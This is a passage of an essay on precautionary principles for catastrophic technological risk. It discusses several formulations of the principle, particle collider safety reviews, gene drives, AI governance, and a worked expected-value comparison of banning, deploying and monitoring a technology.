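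The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further. Under it, people should take "precautionary measures" in response to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The statement does not specify which measures. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its extent, and repairing the damage afterwards. Monitoring could satisfy the statement if it made harm less likely.

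A further sentence makes the statement much stricter by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Critics often take this to mean that a company must prove its product safe with absolute certainty, which nobody could do. Defenders mean a lower standard, such as the one drug companies must meet before they may sell a medicine. The activity stays banned until the company meets that standard. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends this arrangement partly because it requires firms to research the risks of their own products. A company may prefer not to research those risks if its product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

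The burden of proof is easiest to assign when one company makes one product, but many people contribute to an emerging technology, including researchers, investors, suppliers and customers. Turner and Hartzell ask whether shoppers who buy unlabelled genetically modified food are contributing to a risky activity, a question the statement doesn't answer.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

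Sunstein's main criticism is that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option carries risk, including doing nothing. Stopping experiments on a dangerous virus prevents a laboratory leak, for example, but it may also delay a vaccine. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm forbids both the experiments and the decision to stop them. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that spending money against an unlikely disaster can be as sensible as buying insurance, but he objects to the claim that anyone could be cautious about everything at once.

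Sunstein argues that strong versions are popular, even if they give no guidance, because habits of thought hide some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might take away and overlook what it might give them. They tend to believe that nature is benign. They worry more about plane crashes than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. Max More, who proposed the proactionary principle as a rival, also criticizes the neglect of side effects.

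The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein criticizes a version of the principle that is easy to refute. Sunstein assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions require a serious threat, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal. A warning label on a food additive costs little, while decades of exposure to asbestos killed many people.

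Steel's test is that no version of the principle may recommend against its own remedy. The rule "ban any activity that could possibly kill many people" fails this test in the virus case, because a ban that delays a vaccine could possibly kill many people too. To repair the rule, Steel would tighten its knowledge condition only as far as consistency requires. If the rule required a credible mechanism by which the activity could kill millions, it might apply to the experiments but not to the ban. Among the remedies that pass the test, Steel chooses the least burdensome.

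These replies answer the charge of paralysis in general, but existential risks are a harder case. A permanent halt to technology would itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and delaying a defence could leave humanity exposed to a natural pandemic. When people can describe a catastrophe that might follow from either option, the damage condition cannot distinguish between the options, and the choice depends entirely on how good the evidence is for each catastrophe.

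The philosopher Martin Peterson has argued on formal grounds that no serious precautionary principle is consistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of his premises. One of them implies that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome will always exactly make up for worse odds among the ordinary outcomes. Someone who thinks extinction and, say, a poor harvest cannot be measured on a common scale need not accept such a trade. Peterson's proof therefore counts against some versions of the principle, but not against caution in general.

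### Rules for the worst case

Other writers have tried to avoid paralysis by limiting the principle to catastrophes. Many start from a distinction in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Under "risk", people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under "uncertainty", they know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities. Under "ignorance", they do not know all the possible outcomes.

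The best-known rule for deciding under uncertainty is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It can be far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the chance of a 5 is only one in a hundred.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that maximin should apply only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

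1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

If all four conditions hold, Gardiner's rule requires the option with the best worst case. For a technology that might end civilization, that option is often a ban. It could also be monitoring, if the monitors could detect the danger and stop the work in time.

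The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may care little about a new medical technology, but someone with a fatal disease cares a lot. One critic of Gardiner's rule doubts that any formula captures what people mean by caution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) cites navigators' varied safety practices, which nobody can rank on one scale from weak to strong.

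Another rule, minimax regret, sounds as cautious as maximin but can conflict with it. It selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where "regret" is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that any choice would have given in the same circumstances. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed the conflict with the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding an iron compound might save the lake but would harm the animals that drink there. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5. Scientists disagree about whether the compound would save the lake, the lake would recover without it, or the lake will die either way.

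If people add the compound, the worst outcome is a dead lake and harmed animals, a loss of 17. If they do nothing, the worst outcome is a loss of 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But if the compound would have worked, doing nothing means a loss of 12 instead of 5, a regret of 7. The greatest regret from acting is 5, so minimax regret favours acting, and the advice to be cautious does not determine which rule to use.

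Both rules ignore probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes a middle position that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes but still counts the others. It argues that the best reason for this weighting is a dislike of risk rather than of unknown odds. Such a position seems better suited to existential risk, because experts usually have some rough idea of which dangers are more likely.

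Sunstein also proposed his own principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He reasoned that people often fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later, and that uncertainty calls for different treatment from measurable risk. A companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), adds that regulators facing irreversible harm should pay to keep their options open until they know more.

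Even a small chance of disaster can matter when judged by expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as a certain disaster that kills 8,000, even without counting future generations. On this reasoning, the response should be stronger when the expected loss is larger. Monitoring and preparation will often be justified, but a ban is justified only when the danger outweighs the harm the ban would do.

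### The argument from ruin

The strictest of the five versions comes from the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors. Their 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguishes recoverable harm from ruin. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot keep playing, just as a species cannot recover from extinction. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that society should not weigh a technology's benefits against a risk of ruin.

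Part of their case is arithmetic. Suppose that a society takes a risk with a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, survives, and takes another like it. The chance of surviving each risk is 0.999, so if the risks are independent, the chance of ruin over a thousand of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent, the same as for a thousand draws from Bostrom's urn if one ball in a thousand is black. After 5,000 such risks it is more than 99 percent. Each risk looks acceptable by itself, and the argument for accepting one is equally good for the next. Smaller risks only postpone the result. At one in ten thousand, the figure that Taleb and colleagues use, it takes 10,000 exposures instead of 1,000 to reach 63 percent.

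This is a powerful argument against judging each risk separately, but it assumes that the risks recur at about the same size. If a society learned from experience and halved the risk each time, starting at 0.1 percent, the total chance of ruin would never reach 0.2 percent. The arithmetic therefore supports limiting the total risk rather than banning every risk. For example, to keep the total risk over a thousand exposures to 1 percent, each exposure could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000.

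Taleb and colleagues justify a ban by also treating the harm of ruin as infinite, because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But by this reasoning, an even chance of extinction is no worse than a chance of one in a trillion. Doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid that a new technology might have deflected. A rule to make extinction as unlikely as possible would distinguish between these risks, but it would sometimes favour the new technology.

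Taleb and colleagues restrict their principle to harm that can spread through the whole system. They would not apply it to nuclear energy, because they consider the harm from a reactor accident limited and fairly well understood. They would apply it to genetically modified organisms, which they think could spread harm globally, and they call for "severe limits" on them. They reject a good safety record as evidence against ruin, but they treat ordinary natural variation as practically free of such risk because the Earth has survived so much of it. Whether the principle applies to a technology therefore depends almost entirely on whether its potential harm is classified as local or systemic, and specialists may well disagree about that.

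The five versions fill Manson's slots as follows.

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No delaying cost-effective measures because of uncertainty | At most a duty to study; permits monitoring or a ban |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Unspecified precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof | A ban until proponents meet the standard |
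| Maximin rule (2006) | Unacceptable outcomes | Realistic threats without reliable probabilities | The option with the best worst case | A ban, unless monitoring could prevent the worst case |
| Catastrophic harm rule (2006) | Catastrophe | A possible worst case, even an unlikely one | Precautions against the worst case | Often monitoring; a ban if the expected loss is large enough |
| Ruin rule (2014) | Irreversible harm that spreads globally | Suspected risk without near-certainty of safety | Avoidance at all costs | A ban, or a redesign that makes ruin impossible |

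### How plausible a disaster has to be

A strict rule with a loose knowledge condition is open to abuse, because anyone can imagine a disaster. Manson tests the extreme case, which he calls the "catastrophe principle" and which requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible for all anyone knows. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The usual reply is that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe out of fear. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle also rules out every remedy it requires.

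The obvious solution is to count only plausible threats. The bioethicist David Resnik proposes reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and he judges plausibility by scientific standards such as coherence with accepted theory, explanatory power and analogy with known cases. He does not require a plausible threat to be probable. Randall asks for "credible scientific evidence" of a plausible threat. Either standard would exclude a curse on a laboratory but include an engineered virus, since viruses kill people and biologists know how to modify them.

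Turner and Hartzell see a difficulty with all such standards. The higher the threshold, the more science people need before they can apply the principle, which was meant to guide them when the science is missing. This difficulty is real for inventions in Bostrom's urn whose dangers nobody has yet imagined. It matters less for dangers that somebody can describe, because showing that a mechanism is credible takes much less evidence than showing that it will operate.

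The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the bigger the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency doctors already work this way, accepting many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Criminal courts, by contrast, accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid convicting the innocent.

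Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He argues that the heavier burden falls on anyone who wants to dismiss a risk of extinction, who must be extremely confident because the consequences of being wrong are so severe. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests, as a rough standard, that the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species should be no higher. NASA's managers had aimed at a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle. The agency's engineers estimated it at nearer 1 in 100, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986.

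Price's rule is convincing about which dangers deserve attention, but it doesn't settle how to respond. If the bar for taking a danger seriously is low, the same low bar applies to the possibility that a ban might be catastrophic. The best solution is to set a separate bar for each remedy. A credible mechanism should be enough to justify study and monitoring, which cost little and seldom do much damage. A long or worldwide ban can do great damage, so it needs better evidence that the danger is real and that the ban would reduce the total risk. Randall's general formula similarly ties stronger remedies to stronger evidence and worse threats. He also favours remedies that produce new evidence, and would accept weaker initial evidence for those likely to do so.

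### Precaution against what nobody has thought of

Plausibility thresholds apply to dangers that someone has described, but economists have also tried to model dangers that nobody has thought to describe. In standard logical models, a person cannot believe that there are possibilities of which they are unaware. In a 2013 paper, Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people can nevertheless infer from experience that they are probably missing something, because they remember being surprised and notice others overlooking things they themselves can see.

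If most surprises are unpleasant, regulators have a reason for precaution. Suppose a regulator must choose between an option whose consequences are well understood and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". An analysis that counts only the known risks will underestimate the harm from the unfamiliar option, so the regulator should lean towards the familiar one, even without being able to name anything that might go wrong.

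Dominitz and Manski (2026) give this reasoning a simple mathematical form in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They list the known possibilities and add a catch-all, "none of the above". They assign each possibility a weight from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Since nobody knows what would happen in the catch-all case, they assume only limits on how much worse one option could be than the other.

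Suppose the new technology has a weighted advantage of *D* over restraint in the known cases, and that in the catch-all case, which has weight *m*, it does worse than restraint by at least *L* and at most *U*. Someone who adds up the weighted results should choose restraint if *mL* is greater than *D*, and the technology if *D* is greater than *mU*. If *D* is between *mL* and *mU*, the sums don't determine the choice.

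For example, suppose the technology is better by 10 in the one known case, which has full weight. Give the catch-all a weight of 0.05, and let the technology do worse there by between 100 and 1,000. Then *mL* is 5 and *mU* is 50, and since 10 lies between them, adding up does not settle the choice. Minimax regret favors restraint, because the greatest weighted regret is 50 from using the technology and 10 from restraint.

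The result depends on the assumption that surprises count only against the technology. A surprise could be just as bad for restraint, for example if a new disease arrives that the abandoned research would have cured. If restraint could also do worse by up to 1,000, its greatest regret rises to 50 and the two options tie. This is a numerical version of Manson's objection. Assuming one-sided surprises is reasonable when the decision is whether to release a self-copying organism, but much less so when it is whether to stop medical research. Dominitz and Manski concede that people may find it hard to choose a weight for the catch-all, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can use such weights.

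### The particle collider reviews

Physicists have already had to apply precaution to a suggested danger of extinction. Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new collider in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, the speck of strange matter in Bostrom's example, or a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review these fears, and they reported in 1999 that the experiments were safe. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008 that reached the same conclusion.

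The main argument relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years. Many of these collisions are at least as energetic as those in the colliders, and both bodies still exist. The comparison is imperfect because whatever a cosmic ray creates moves so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while a collider could create something slow enough to stay. For black holes, the 2008 review therefore drew on work about white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are so dense that they would stop even a fast-moving black hole, and astronomers can see that they still exist.

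Physicists at first disagreed about how small a risk had to be to be acceptable. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster was below 1 in 50 million and considered this reassuring. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied in 2004 that with 6 billion people alive, a chance of that size allowed for an expected 120 deaths. Few laboratories would get permission for an experiment with that many expected deaths. Kent argued that, by the standards governments apply to radiation, an acceptable risk would be no more than about 1 in a million billion per year. He was right that the limit of 1 in 50 million could not justify the experiment by itself, although it was only an upper limit and the theoretical case for safety was much stronger.

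Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a deeper problem in a 2010 paper. A calculated probability is reliable only if the calculation is. Let *X* be the disaster and let *A* mean that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the disaster can happen in two ways that do not overlap. The probability of a disaster together with a sound argument is P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*), where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The probability of a disaster together with a flawed argument is P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*). Adding them gives

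P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Calculating the reported figure more precisely would hardly change the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, such as the one about lithium in the Castle Bravo test.

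The formula does not show that colliders are dangerous. Even if the safety argument is flawed, P(*X*|not *A*) may be extremely small, because most things do not destroy the Earth. The formula does suggest asking reviewers for independent safety arguments rather than greater precision in one. Two arguments that each have a one in a thousand chance of failing have a one in a million chance of both failing, if their failures are independent. The observations of dense stars therefore add more assurance than another decimal place in the first calculation would have. However, nearly all the reviewers were particle physicists and may have shared some assumptions.

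The five precautionary principles also give different answers about the colliders. Rio requires nothing beyond what the laboratories did. Wingspread places the burden of proof on the laboratories, which accepted it, but also requires a democratic process that includes everyone affected, in this case all of humanity, and neither laboratory held one. Under Gardiner's rule, the answer depends on whether the threat is realistic, which was the question in dispute. Sunstein's catastrophic harm rule requires a comparison like Kent's. The rule from Taleb's group seems to require a ban wherever a suspicion of ruin remains, although its exemption for variations that have already occurred in nature might cover the colliders.

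The ruin arithmetic also overstates the risk of running a collider many times, because it treats the runs as independent gambles when they all depend on the same facts of nature. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that physics permits a disaster in such a machine, and any such disaster would happen almost at once, the total risk after a thousand runs is still about 0.1 percent. The Large Hadron Collider has caused no such disaster since its first collisions in November 2009. This is evidence about the safety of machines of that energy, but it came too late to inform the decision to switch the collider on.

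### Gene drives

Gene drives are a harder test because their benefits could be large and their effects are meant to spread. An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. A modification can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, and to protect endangered species from invasive ones. A drive could also damage an ecosystem, and people may be unable to recall it.

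A gene drive against malaria does not meet Gardiner's conditions, because people in malarial countries care a great deal about the possible gain. Under Wingspread, developers would have to show that the drive is safe before releasing it, but cage trials cannot reproduce a whole ecosystem. The ruin rule would probably forbid release, since the organism is engineered, its effects spread and the change may be irreversible. Yet the likely worst case is the loss of a species or the disruption of an ecosystem, which is serious but far short of human extinction.

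In 2016, a committee of the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended a more targeted form of caution. Gregory Kaebnick, a committee member and scholar at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, developed its reasoning with colleagues in *Precaution and governance of emerging technologies* (Kaebnick et al., 2016). They propose measures against specific concerns, such as unwanted changes in a modified organism's genome or ecosystem, instead of a moratorium on all research until strict global oversight exists. They describe a route to possible release with "flashing red lights, checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades".

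This approach ties the remedy to the evidence and lets research produce the information needed for later decisions. However, a checkpoint helps only if the danger becomes apparent before the irreversible step. Laboratory tests of a gene drive, for example, may not predict how it behaves in a forest. For a technology that threatens human survival, the strictest checkpoint must therefore come before the first step that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, even if that step is an experiment rather than a product launch. Something like the ruin rule is appropriate at that point, provided that a credible mechanism for catastrophe exists and that refusing would not create a comparable danger. Sunstein's more flexible rule suits earlier, reversible work better.

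### Whether the principle binds states on artificial intelligence

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to act on AI. In their view, the precautionary principle is no longer confined to environmental law but has become a general principle of international law that covers threats to human existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree about the probability. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a duty to reduce that risk and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction.

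They also argue that existing rules leave a gap. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans some uses of AI and requires that people be able to shut down certain systems, but it does not directly address human extinction. If a legal duty already exists, states could build on it when they negotiate over this risk.

The argument depends on a contested first step. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but that case was about mining the seabed. The United States has long resisted the idea of a universal principle, and in 2002 one of its officials compared it to a unicorn. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle helps much with AI, because experts disagree about whether the evidence meets any reasonable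 knowledge condition and the principle provides no way to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers.

Even if a court accepted the duty, it would still have to decide which remedy the duty requires, because the right to life does not settle this. One government might claim to meet its obligation by paying for safety tests, while another might think the same obligation required a ban on training the most powerful systems.

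## The argument for monitoring before harm occurs

Two reports by Oxford researchers in 2014 argued that work to reduce the risk of extinction should begin before a dangerous technology has harmed anyone. One was the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, by seven researchers including Bostrom. The other was the chapter in which Beckstead and Ord estimated the natural risk of extinction. Both discuss engineered viruses, artificial intelligence and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). The brief also discusses machines such as 3D printers, which might one day let people make powerful weapons at home.

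Their case has four premises:

1. People cannot learn to manage such dangers by trial and error.
2. A dangerous technology may develop suddenly.
3. Control becomes difficult once knowledge of the technology has spread.
4. Safety from a global catastrophe is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they have paid for it, so markets and politicians supply too little.

If all four claims are true, a government that waits for the first disaster may not get another chance to prepare, and nobody else is likely to have prepared.

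### How well the 2014 premises hold up

Nobody could learn from extinction afterwards, but many disasters have smaller versions that people can study. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews four decades of managing technological risks and counts nuclear power and civil aviation among the successes, partly because both industries learn from failures that kill nobody. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may kill about 4,000 more through cancer, but people could still learn from it. Small failures are less informative when a danger has no small version. For example, a self-copying organism may die out after each of ten releases and spread everywhere after the eleventh. Trial and error therefore remains useful where minor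 accidents have the same causes as major ones.

The evidence for sudden development comes mainly from nuclear weapons. The United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, with a weapon about a thousand times as powerful as any before it. One case does not show that such speed is normal, and Drexler's molecular assemblers have taken far longer than their proponents expected. But the premise is only that development may be sudden, and experts have not been able to rule that out. Beckstead and Ord describe a 2012 survey of AI researchers, to which only 29 of the 100 approached replied. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2024, and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Three years earlier, a panel of about 20 leading figures in the field had recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were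 unlikely.

Monitors also have less time when a technology develops suddenly, though a fast and secret project can leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb.

On the third premise, the Oxford brief agrees with Joy that engineered viruses would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, and warns that a single undetected terrorist group might one day make and release one. Parson noted in 2016 that gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200, although they could do little. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax showed that knowledge and equipment are not enough without skill.

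People can also lose control of a technology by coming to depend on it. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If a country did this for years and then stopped abruptly, the suppressed warming might arrive all at once. Keeping the method secret would not prevent this. The premise is more accurate if it includes dependence as well as the spread of knowledge.

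For the fourth premise, the brief offers a rough calculation. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes a dollar next year worth about 97 cents today, all future output had a present value of more than $2,000 trillion, even without growth. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford had put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by technology at more than 10 percent over the next century, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. If such a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the value of future output, the expected loss each year would be

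0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion

The result is no more reliable than the 10 percent figure, which was a guess by attendees of a conference on global risks. The result also suggests that free riding explains only part of the neglect. A country with a quarter of the world economy would bear about $50 billion of that annual loss, so it could justify a large safety budget on self-interest alone.

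The brief's other explanations therefore matter more. Officials would have to act on speculation. The costs of regulation fall on a few industries that lobby against it, while nobody notices when it prevents a disaster. Politicians facing an upcoming election gain little by protecting people who are not yet born. Governments overcame such obstacles with the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but by then scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

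Together, the premises support early preparation more strongly than early restraint. The brief concedes that many risks are too poorly understood to justify confident action against a specific outcome. It recommends paying scientists to report possible dangers in their own fields, creating an anonymous channel for safety concerns, and requiring laboratories that do dangerous work to insure against catastrophic accidents. It also proposes a central register of researchers in the most dangerous fields, which would be surveillance as well as monitoring.

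### Collingridge's dilemma and its exceptions

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but do not yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become expensive and slow, because industries, habits and whole cities have grown around the technology. One of his examples is the car. In 1900 a government could have restricted petrol engines with little disruption, but nobody knew that their exhaust could produce smog. Scientists discovered this in Los Angeles in the 1950s, when the city already depended on cars.

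Monitoring addresses the early half of the dilemma by trying to produce knowledge sooner. Collingridge was at least as interested in the later half. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists his remedies, which many who cite the dilemma overlook. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, and to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. He also warned of what he called the "hedging circle". Planners who expect energy demand to grow build extra power stations to be safe, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the higher demand seems to prove the forecast right.

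These remedies make mistakes easier to correct, so they are of little use against a mistake that nobody survives. For such cases, Collingridge's advice amounts to avoiding the irreversible step. He also distrusted experts, partly because he worried that a few people could dominate a field, and this is a problem for proposals that rely on experts to do the monitoring. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of the leading authority on lead in the environment determined a safety limit that turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over it.

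Parson tested the dilemma against the historical record and found that it is often less severe than it sounds. A new technology may cause harm in a familiar way. Nobody needs years of experience with a new type of factory to know that its soot will damage lungs, since invention "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Governments also have unusual power over scientific research, because they fund much of it and can pause it. Biologists paused some of the first gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s and resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

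Control was slowest when scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred, as with the gases that destroy ozone. Parson also expects trouble where the danger depends on how people choose to use a technology, and where one name, such as "artificial intelligence" or "synthetic biology", covers many different activities. The technologies that worry people who study existential risk often have several of these features. Parson admits that some of the cases he counts as successes may have been luck. Nothing terrible followed the gene-splicing experiments, but this does not show that the scientists who approved them could have recognized a real danger.

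Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (*TIME*, 2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. His estimate is rough and reflects several basic disputes about AI that he does not expect anyone to settle before it is too late to change course.

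Irving's version is more severe than Collingridge's. Controlling cars late was costly and slow but possible, while controlling a hostile superintelligence late might not be. However, open disputes do not by themselves make the odds 50 percent, and someone equally uncertain could defend 5 percent. Monitoring is also not enough if the decisive evidence will arrive too late, and Irving thinks the time to pause AI development is now.

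### What it is worth to wait and learn

Since 1974, economists have studied whether to wait for evidence. That year, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France independently showed why a chance to learn can favour caution. Arrow and Fisher considered a wild area that people could develop now or later but could never restore.

Suppose that developing a valley is worth 3, while leaving it wild is equally likely to be worth 0 or 5. Leaving it wild is worth 2.5 on average, so development looks better. But suppose that waiting a year would reveal the wild valley's true value and reduce the value of development only to 2.7. People could then develop the valley if it is worth 0 wild and keep it if it is worth 5. Waiting is therefore worth 3.85 on average, more than either choice made today.

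Economists call the value of the information gained by such a delay "quasi-option value". The OECD gives three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. All three are necessary. If people could restore the valley for nothing, they could develop it and learn at the same time. Without an opportunity to learn, waiting would only postpone the same uncertain choice.

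Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved that the option value of waiting can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole, although some of his results change if people can develop an area partially. In an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), he drew attention to the assumption in Arrow and Fisher's model that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption matters a great deal for new technologies, because if people can learn only by going ahead, they learn nothing by waiting.

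Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. In their model, people's consumption today adds to a stock of something that may prove harmful, such as a pollutant, and scientists will know more about the harm later. People therefore have a reason to hold back until they know more, but they also have less need to sacrifice today because better knowledge will help them cope later. In a standard version of the model, the prospect of better science justifies more restraint now only if relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth, is below 1. Many economists put it higher. The expectation of knowing more later is therefore a weak argument for restraint unless the step in question is hard to reverse.

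### A worked example

Suppose that a new technology brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe, but has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 2,000. Deploying it now is worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1

A ban is worth 0, so it is better than immediate deployment. Now suppose that society can instead monitor the technology for a year and deploy it only if no alarm sounds. The monitoring costs 1, and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 9. The monitors detect 80 percent of real dangers and raise a false alarm about 5 percent of safe technologies. This option is worth

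0.99 × 0.95 × 9 − 0.01 × 0.20 × 2,000 − 1 ≈ 3.5

About 94 percent of the time, the technology is safe and raises no alarm, which adds about 8.5 to the expected value of monitoring. In 0.2 percent of cases, it is dangerous and the monitors miss it, which subtracts 4. After the cost of monitoring is deducted, the expected value is about 3.5, the highest of the three options.

The result depends heavily on how many dangers the monitors detect.

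| Dangers detected | Value of monitoring, then deploying if no alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | −12.5 |
| 50% | −2.5 |
| 63% | about 0 |
| 80% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 7.5 |

Below about 63 percent, monitoring is worse than a ban. If the monitors detect nothing, it is also worse than immediate deployment, because society spends a year on monitoring and then takes the same risk.

False alarms matter much less. Among 10,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous and the monitors would catch 80 of them, but they would also raise 495 false alarms. About 86 percent of alarms would be false, but it would still be right to act on every one, because each would mean roughly a one in seven chance of losing 2,000. With 80 percent detection, the false alarm rate could rise from 5 to almost 44 percent before a ban became the better choice. This calculation does not account for the possibility that the public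 might stop listening after seeing six false alarms for every true one.

Monitoring is also the best option only when the chance of danger is in a middle range. With the other numbers unchanged, immediate deployment is better below about 0.15 percent, because the benefits lost to delay outweigh the harm avoided. A ban is better above about 1.8 percent, because monitors would miss too many dangers. At Irving's even odds, monitors would have to detect about 99.7 percent of dangers to do better than a ban, which helps explain why someone with his beliefs asks for a pause.

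Similarly, if the disaster cost 200,000 instead of 2,000, monitoring would need a detection rate of about 99.6 percent. This is a problem for anyone who recommends monitoring as a moderate answer to extinction risk, since extinction is the largest possible loss. But the example favours bans by giving them a value of exactly zero. A real ban may fail or delay a defence against another catastrophe. Economists who model growth alongside extinction risk try to account for such effects.

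### Watching for what nobody has foreseen

The central objection to monitoring, that nobody can watch for a wholly unforeseeable danger, is correct for some dangers but does not rule out useful monitoring in general. People who fear unknown inventions seem especially exposed to this objection, because they argue that the danger may be invisible until it is too late. But if no more than 30 percent of dangers give no sign, and monitors catch nine in ten of the others, they will still detect at least 63 percent overall. Nobody knows the true proportion of dangers that give no sign, but the case for monitoring does not require it to be zero.

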